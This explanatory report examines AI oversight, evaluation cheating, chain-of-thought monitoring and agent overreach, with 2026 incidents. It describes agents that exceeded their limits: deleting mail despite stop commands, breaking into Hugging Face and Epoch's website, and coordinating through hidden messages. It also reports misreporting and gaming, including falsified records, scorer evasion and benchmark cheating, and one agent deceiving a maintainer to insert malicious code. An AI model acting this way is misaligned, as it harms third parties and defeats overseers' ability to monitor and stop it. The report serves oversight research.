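
The third step of the procedure needs correct labels, just as sandwiching needs an expert. Researchers can therefore test these methods only on tasks that somebody can already judge. They have to assume the results carry over to tasks that nobody can judge.

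### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how far a supervisor can fall behind before oversight fails. They set up games between a *Guard*, the overseer, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get past it. Language models played both parts. From the results, each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the ratings are G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is

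1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning if the ratings are equal, and a one in eleven chance if it is 400 points behind. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model could play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model played perfectly. Results from a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

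They also modelled *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose a Guard beats a Houdini of equal general ability 76% of the time but has to oversee one rated 500 points higher, and each point of general rating adds one point to both game ratings:

| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
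|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

Two smaller steps are slightly better than one large one, but with more than two, the added chances of failure outweigh the benefit of easier steps. Nesting helps much more when Guards start with a larger advantage.

Engels and colleagues calculated the best result for a Houdini whose general rating was 400 points above the first Guard's:

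| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify, with four other villagers, the one player secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that the Houdini has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, with a third model narrating | 9.4% |

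Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who guessed at random would score 50%. More encouragingly, on most of the question sets, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. The more capable models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but no better at hiding a working one, so the game partly measured programming skill.

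These rates are extrapolations from fitted lines, and nobody ran the nested versions. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but in real oversight one step's failure might make the next more likely. The researchers told the models to deceive, and instructed deception may not resemble deception that arises in training. The flaws were often obvious to a human reader, whereas a real attack could spread across many files. Describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than escaping. The Guards also lacked advantages a real overseer might have, such as access to the inside of the model or the power to switch it off.

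The low figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often real oversight would fail, but the risk of at least one failure still grows with repetition. If each new generation of models required one successful round of oversight, and each round had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of no failures would drop below half after seven generations. With a 1% chance of failing, it would take 69 generations.

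### Code review at double the volume

Software companies check work of this kind every day. A programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to a program, and a colleague usually reviews it before it is merged into the program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI raised submissions to about 1.46 times what they would otherwise have been, though developers chose when to start using it. By April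 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

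People reviewed more pull requests in April 2026 than in early 2025, though a smaller share of the total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. People reviewed about 89 of the 100 and 211 of the 310, and commented on about 39 and 65 respectively. The number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

The company's measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. The share that reverted an earlier change did not rise. Developers also did not make an unusual number of bug fixes in the two weeks after their AI-written changes.

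One explanation is that the review was sound. Human reviewers may previously have spent time on changes that did not need it, and the automated reviewers may have caught mistakes that people used to catch. Reviewers also scrutinized AI-written code, leaving about 9% more comments on it than on other changes by the same author in the same month and taking about 20% longer from first review to merging.

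But a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality when approval has become easier to get. Changes are reverted only when someone notices a fault, so a security hole that nobody finds for two years leads to no revert in that time. Developers also submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or new.

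The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but probably not all the extra ones did, since each reviewer had twice as many to handle and the changes had become longer. Human review therefore probably became shallower. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality by April 2026 but could not rule out slower damage. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI tools and many new programs to work on.

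Shallow review also occurs in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests from people working with AI closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He et al. saw no increase in rounds. The analysis of conversations covers only changes that somebody discussed, so it doesn't rule out that many others passed unread.

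### Tests that models can cheat

People who test AI models also have to judge work, and usually leave the marking to a program. METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. It gives the model tasks of known length and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

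1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and k is 1, the model completes 83% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is only two and a half hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

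| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR called none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success gives credit for a different skill. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Without a reliable measure of a model's ability, nobody can say how far its users fall short of it.

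METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this partly on test results supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR said this had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

Time horizons were uncertain even without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left too few failures to show the limit of its ability.

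In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But they did worse at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are more realistic, but they again require a human marker.

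Critics think the emphasis on automatic marking makes models look more useful than they are. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real work. For example, the tasks did not involve other agents, and few carried a severe penalty for mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's records of its own staff's work show much shorter horizons, which grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. METR may still have measured its tasks correctly, because a model could be very good at long tasks with a clear finish and still need frequent help at a company where people disagree about what they want.

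### Reading a model's reasoning

A supervisor who cannot check an answer may still learn something from how the model reached it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and engineers call this text the *chain of thought*. A plan to cheat may appear there before it appears in the result.

According to NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?*, 40 researchers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that this view might not last. Anthropic had tested it that year by giving models hints about the answers to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) cautions, citing later research, that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. An explanation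 may therefore leave something out and still be mostly faithful.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less dependable for monitoring than its predecessor's. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting similar designs and making reasoning even harder to read. A later OpenAI study, which Inc. Russia describes, attributes the decline partly to the model's greater ability and partly to design, training methods and the wish to save computing power. A smaller model that writes out more reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes less, and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run. Companies can therefore make reasoning somewhat easier to monitor by spending more.

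In a British government simulation that Exame describes, a model monitoring another model missed more violations when it saw the other model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Nobody has established why, but a plausible justification may persuade a monitor the way a confident wrong answer persuades a human judge. Other experiments have found that the reasoning reveals problems that the actions alone do not.

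In an experiment described in METR (2026)'s February progress report, detection depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent it watched. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI combines several kinds of check: probes look for patterns inside the model, other models examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigating agents read the full record when necessary. People step in when the system alerts them. This lets a small staff supervise far more activity than they could read, but they will probably never see a violation that all the automated checks miss.

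A fall in the number of alerts would be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, because this suggested that the company would also notice worse misconduct. METR says it could become more worried if later models show much less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Telling that apart from a real improvement would require much deeper access to a company's systems than outside testers usually get before a release.

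## Whether AI agents keep to what they were asked to do, 2025 and 2026

An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses software tools to take many actions in sequence, such as sending email, editing files or buying things. It can finish a task correctly and still do something along the way that its user never allowed. Someone who checks only the finished work may not notice.

### How an agent is directed

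The user first tells the agent in writing what to do and often what not to do. Tool permissions limit what the agent can do, so an agent with read-only access to a mailbox cannot delete anything from it. The software may also pause before certain actions until the user approves them, and the user can send a stop command.

An agent's *authorization scope* is the set of actions a user has permitted it to take. In ordinary software, permissions can define this exactly, since a phone app either has access to the camera or does not. An instruction like "Tidy up my inbox" is much less exact, because the agent has to work out whether tidying includes deleting and whether last week's newsletter counts as clutter.

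Permissions only partly solve this, because a user who wants an agent to delete junk mail usually has to give it access that would let it delete other mail too. The limit to junk mail is then set only by the user's instruction. Unlike a permission, which a program outside the model enforces, an instruction is text that the model may misread, ignore or lose.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved, but it began deleting mail.

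Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident, with a picture of the conversation on her phone. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash all mail from before 15 February that was not on a keep list. She had to run to her Mac mini to stop it.

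Yue said this happened because the inbox was too big. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a shorter summary. Engineers call this *compaction*. Yue said her instruction to wait disappeared during compaction.

The same instruction had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that the Meta executive called relying on that test a "rookie mistake". The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the test could not reveal the fault. Naval crews who practised on stationary targets at known ranges had a similar problem.

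The instruction failed when it dropped out of the agent's text. Yue could partly observe the agent because she could see its commands on her phone, but nothing showed her that the instruction was gone. She tried to correct the agent and to stop it from her phone, and both attempts failed.

Yue may have used the wrong words. Readers told her that OpenClaw already recognised a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*. The notes for a test version numbered 24 February, the day after Willison's post, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new phrases that halt the agent (OpenClaw (2026)). The notes do not mention Yue, but the phrases match two of her messages. A longer list helps, but users should not have to guess which phrase will stop the agent.

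It is unclear how much mail she lost. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that the agent attempted to delete her emails. Read-only access would have prevented the episode, and the agent did not need to delete anything to make suggestions.

A working stop command is also no use if the agent finishes acting before anyone can give it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly documented incidents. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

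Wang and colleagues found that 261 of the incidents involved an AI system going beyond what its user understood the task to be. In 170 of these, the user was taking part at each step. In one, a student asked an image editor for a more professional headshot and it lightened her skin. AI systems can therefore overstep even when a user is involved throughout, although agents that work alone can do more before anyone sees it. The counts include only incidents that became public, so they do not show how often such failures happen.

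### AuthorizationBench

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure overstepping under controlled conditions. They turned 44 documented cases of an agent exceeding its authority into tasks, then produced 242 variations. These 286 tasks make up AuthorizationBench, which they released in October 2026.

Each task has an *authorization contract*, which consists of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions the instruction does not authorize. In one task, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent completes the task if it reports the correct fix, but the user did not authorize it to post on the forum from the user's account. An agent that publishes the user's code there and then reports the correct fix has completed the task but exceeded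 its authority.

The tasks ran in a sandbox, a simulated set of files and online services. The researchers left the forbidden actions possible to see what agents would do when nothing prevented them. An agent could always complete the task without overstepping. It could also ask a simulated user questions, and the user would refuse any proposal outside the scope.

The study tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools and keep it running. Each of the 24 configurations attempted every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another AI model judged whether the agent had taken any action on the forbidden list. A person checked 100 of the runs and agreed with that model about overstepping in 97.

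| Runs | Share that exceeded the authorization |
|---|---|
| All | 19.2% |
| Best configuration (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort) | 10.5% |
| Worst configuration (GLM 5.3, high effort) | 26.6% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Agent consulted the user before completing the task | 14.0% |
| Agent did not | 21.6% |

Agents completed the task in 92% of runs and took a forbidden action in 19.1% of those. Configurations that completed more tasks did not reliably overstep more or less often than the others. The harness could matter as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

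More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Across combinations of model and harness, the change ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, and none was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A model that has misjudged what it is allowed to do can use the extra reasoning to carry out its mistake more thoroughly.

Agents also overstepped without anyone trying to trick them. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, one version contained a malicious instruction planted in something the agent would read, and the other contained only the kind of pressure that comes up in everyday work. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the planted instruction and 23.5% of runs with the everyday pressure. Developers may have been more successful at training models to distrust suspicious commands than at training them to notice the limits of a normal request.

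In another 91 pairs, one forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and the other would not. Agents took the harmful actions at a rate of 17.9% and the others at 20.8%, too close to establish a difference. A safety test that counts only harmful results would miss much of this behaviour.

The 19.2% figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in daily use. The tasks were based on known failures and included pressures meant to provoke them, and many real systems would block some of the forbidden actions. But the benchmark also misses some overstepping, because it counts only the actions listed for each task. Each task had a five-minute limit, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

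Agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, but this association doesn't show that asking was the cause. Their odds of overstepping were about 40% lower after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and subject area. The agents chose when to ask, however, and whatever made an agent cautious enough to ask in a particular run may also have kept it within bounds. An experiment that required some agents, chosen at random, to ask could test whether asking itself reduces overstepping.

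### Knowing when to ask

An agent that asked about everything would rarely overstep, but it would save its user little work. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models can tell when to act and when to check first or refuse. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model has to choose whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse.

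Many scenarios come in pairs that are meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. In the first version the agent would move a picture to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, and in the second it would delete the picture permanently.

Three computer science students labelled the scenarios. Ten models, shown the same proposed actions, wrongly chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, depending on the model. They wrongly held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most would have acted.

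The students also often disagreed with one another, and were unanimous on only 79 scenarios. In twelve pairs, one version of the instruction did not ask for the action at all. For instance, a user might ask for a list of calendar conflicts, and the agent would move a meeting to resolve one. The models became far less willing to act in such cases, but in eight of the twelve, most of the students still favoured acting. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about what the same request permits, so any single rate of overstepping depends partly on who judges what was permitted.

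Agreement with people can also be a poor measure of judgement. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that checked for risky words and for phrases that suggested missing information. It matched the students more often than eight of the ten models did, yet its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs. Changing the question's format shifted one model's rate of choosing to act by 52.5 percentage points.

The models then had to carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools, and all of them asked less often than they had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, and the experiment does not show which difference mattered. For example, the tasks did not include a proposed action or mention permission. The gap may help explain why models that reject unrequested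 actions when judging them still took so many in AuthorizationBench.

Clear rules helped a great deal. When a written policy determined the right answer, the three models that Pochampally tested got 97% to 100% of decisions right, and their only mistakes were asking unnecessary questions. Users can therefore reduce overstepping by stating what needs approval. But they have to foresee the case, and the rule has to stay in the model's context, since even a clear instruction can be lost to compaction, as Yue's was.

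### When people write the rules

If people wrote their rules into the permission system, the agent could not lose them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

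One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and sending ten to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Approved each action | AI review first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
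| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, the share they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action and 14.5 points lower than in the group with AI review. Only the larger difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Some of the rule-writers joined the study in a later recruitment round that did not assign people at random.

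Participants in this group postponed most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The agent carried out 148 overreach actions in this group. Participants had personally approved 133 of them, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

It is not clear why people who had written rules approved requests so readily. Those most opposed to an action may have chosen "never", so the requests went to more willing people, but that would not explain why the group as a whole blocked less. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

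The AI reviewer had sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them, so spotting the problem was not enough to prevent it. But some of these approvals may have been sensible. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Once a user knowingly approves an action, it is within the agent's authority, so the study cannot distinguish carelessness from a change of mind. The participants also had no real money or files at stake.

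The results still weaken the case for relying on approval requests. In AuthorizationBench, the simulated user refused every proposal outside the scope, but the people in Yan's study approved 40% to 67% of the overreach they were asked about, depending on the group. Asking a real person first would therefore probably prevent less overstepping than asking the simulated user.

Standing rules also need software that can identify what each tool does. Yan built a classifier that sorted tools by their likely consequences, then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so everyday results might be better.

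### The cost of asking

Participants who decided on every action in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each. That is manageable for 18 actions, but an agent that took 500 would need more than an hour of its user's attention at the same pace. It would also have to wait whenever the user was busy or asleep.

Frequent requests may also make people less careful. Yan cites earlier research on *consent fatigue*, in which people who see repeated prompts start approving them automatically. The experiment does not show how often participants approved something without reading it, because eight seconds is enough to read a short description and people can approve an unwanted action even after reading about it. If fatigue does set in, adding approval requests could make the important ones less effective.

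A badly worded question wastes the user's effort too. When an agent in Pochampally's experiment asked a simple permission question and received a fixed "yes", it went ahead 97.5% of the time. When it asked about timing and received the same answer, it went ahead only a third of the time, because "yes" did not tell it when to act.

Users complain about agents that need too much supervision as well as those that do too much on their own. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, an October study, analysed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They found 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in ways the user did not expect, and sorted them into 23 types. These are some of the most relevant:

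| What the agent did | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have proceeded | 1.2% |

Reports of agents failing to ask outnumbered reports of needless questions by more than three to one. People are more likely to write about a deleted folder than a tedious prompt, so needless questions may still be common. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how many had experienced each type of failure and how often it appeared on Reddit.

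The survey also found that people considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice. This makes occasional supervision risky, especially if the agent misreports its own work. But constant supervision can cancel the benefit of using an agent. According to the researchers' paraphrase, one Reddit user said that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work without it.

Over the period, the share of reports about agents departing from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about agents wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions, and that users responded by giving them larger tasks. The shares alone cannot confirm this, because the share of one type of complaint can fall just from growth in another.

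Software designers can reduce how often an agent has to ask for approval by making its mistakes easier to undo. If an agent can only move files to the trash, its user can safely let it clean a folder without approving each file, and save their attention for actions that are harder to undo, such as payments and messages.

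## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026 and the response

The forbidden actions in AuthorizationBench took place in a simulation, so they affected nobody outside it. In 2026, agents also took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In most of the documented cases, companies and researchers were testing the agents at the time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous work, because they would have hidden the models'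 full ability, and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found that they could leave messages for one another. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages.

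OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. One agent organised much of the earlier work and, while it was active, gave out about a tenth of all assignments.

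The two reports give different motives for the attack by hundreds of agents on another company. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, agents had worked out how to produce answers that would pass, but they assumed that the scorer would also check the records of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They seem to have attacked the company to get round this check, which OpenAI had not built, as far as the investigators could tell.

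Part of the failure was a badly specified task, since OpenAI had not meant to set impossible problems. But some agents also recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined in anyway. OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to training, the stage at which a developer is supposed to correct a model. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent gave itself control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

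### Eleven days on the internet

OpenAI had several chances to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. Three alerts followed:

| Date | What set off the alert | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | Linked the activity to ExploitGym and decided it need not stop the test |
| 5 July | The failure of a shared service that agents had overloaded | Took the service offline, restricted access and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
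| 19 July | Unusual activity by internal accounts | Stopped ExploitGym and on 20 July connected its agents with the break-in |

The agents in the July tests first reached the internet on 8 July, 11 days before the last alert. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

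Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The 27 June alert was harder to interpret than it looks now, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. The 5 July alert was clearer. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared service, but cyber tests restarted two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand how significant the messages were.

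OpenAI also had better monitoring programs, which read the agents' reasoning, but it was not running them during these tests. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own account, these programs would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. At Knight Capital in 2012, by contrast, warnings went out but nobody acted on them.

Stopping the agents took more than one command. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version.

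Wijk and colleagues spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 very long records to examine, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they called often unreliable. MINT Research notes that these agents repeatedly omitted evidence and expressed too much confidence. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. Hugging Face found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so the AI agents' readings are not the only evidence for the main events, but the account of the attacking agents' motives is less certain.

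### An open connection at a British institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, also had an incident later in July. To compare two simulated computer networks, it had seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters, so the agents had no barrier to break through.

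Agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates make the behaviour look more widespread than it was, because one agent took most of the actions during a single long effort.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people to support its proposal, and pressed a real maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

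The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the test machines, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Staff could therefore stop the runs effectively once they were alerted, but they learned of the activity up to three days late because AISI had no monitor designed to follow an evaluation as it ran.

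AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, partly because it was unclear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. An agent that mistakes a real person for a character in an exercise needs different training from one that knowingly deceives a stranger. The distinction matters less for containment, because the maintainer received the same messages either way.

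### The same headline, different faults

Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* warns that treating these incidents as one problem will lead to the wrong remedies. Better barriers might have stopped OpenAI's agents, but AISI had deliberately left the connection open.

Some failures begin with a tester's mistake. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, invented a business as the target of a simulated attack and later discovered that the business's name matched a real internet domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model tried to get into the real site, which it could reach because the test was connected to the internet. The instructions gave the target's location inside the simulation, so the matching name does not fully excuse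 the attempts.

The automatic stop can also fail. ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, describes a case at OpenAI in which an agent got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Monitoring detected it within minutes, but the stopping mechanism did not work and the agent carried on for more than two hours. ynet also reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude broke into outside systems during tests in January. The company found out only in August, although it had already carried out one review.

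### Forty agents and a hotline

In October Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether agents would misbehave when given a task they could not complete. It asked them for the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and told them repeatedly never to give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch has not verified this, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

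On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrators' passwords and private test records. Epoch noticed, put up a decoy and opened a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours the decoy received 36,411 requests and the hotline received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) lists three such events that month and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

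Epoch, the target, noticed the attack before Trajectory Labs, the operator, did. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Trajectory Labs discovered it by reading the agents' records and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised that the site was a copy and reached the real one again, and they kept finding ways round new restrictions. From 26 October Epoch agreed to further experiments, knowing that the agents would have internet access. Trajectory Labs suspended all the tests on 2 November.

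Trajectory Labs had deliberately given the agents an impossible goal, so it was partly responsible for their persistence, but it had not told them to break into anything or impersonate anyone. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the company admitted that it had too few safeguards and should have got Epoch's permission first.

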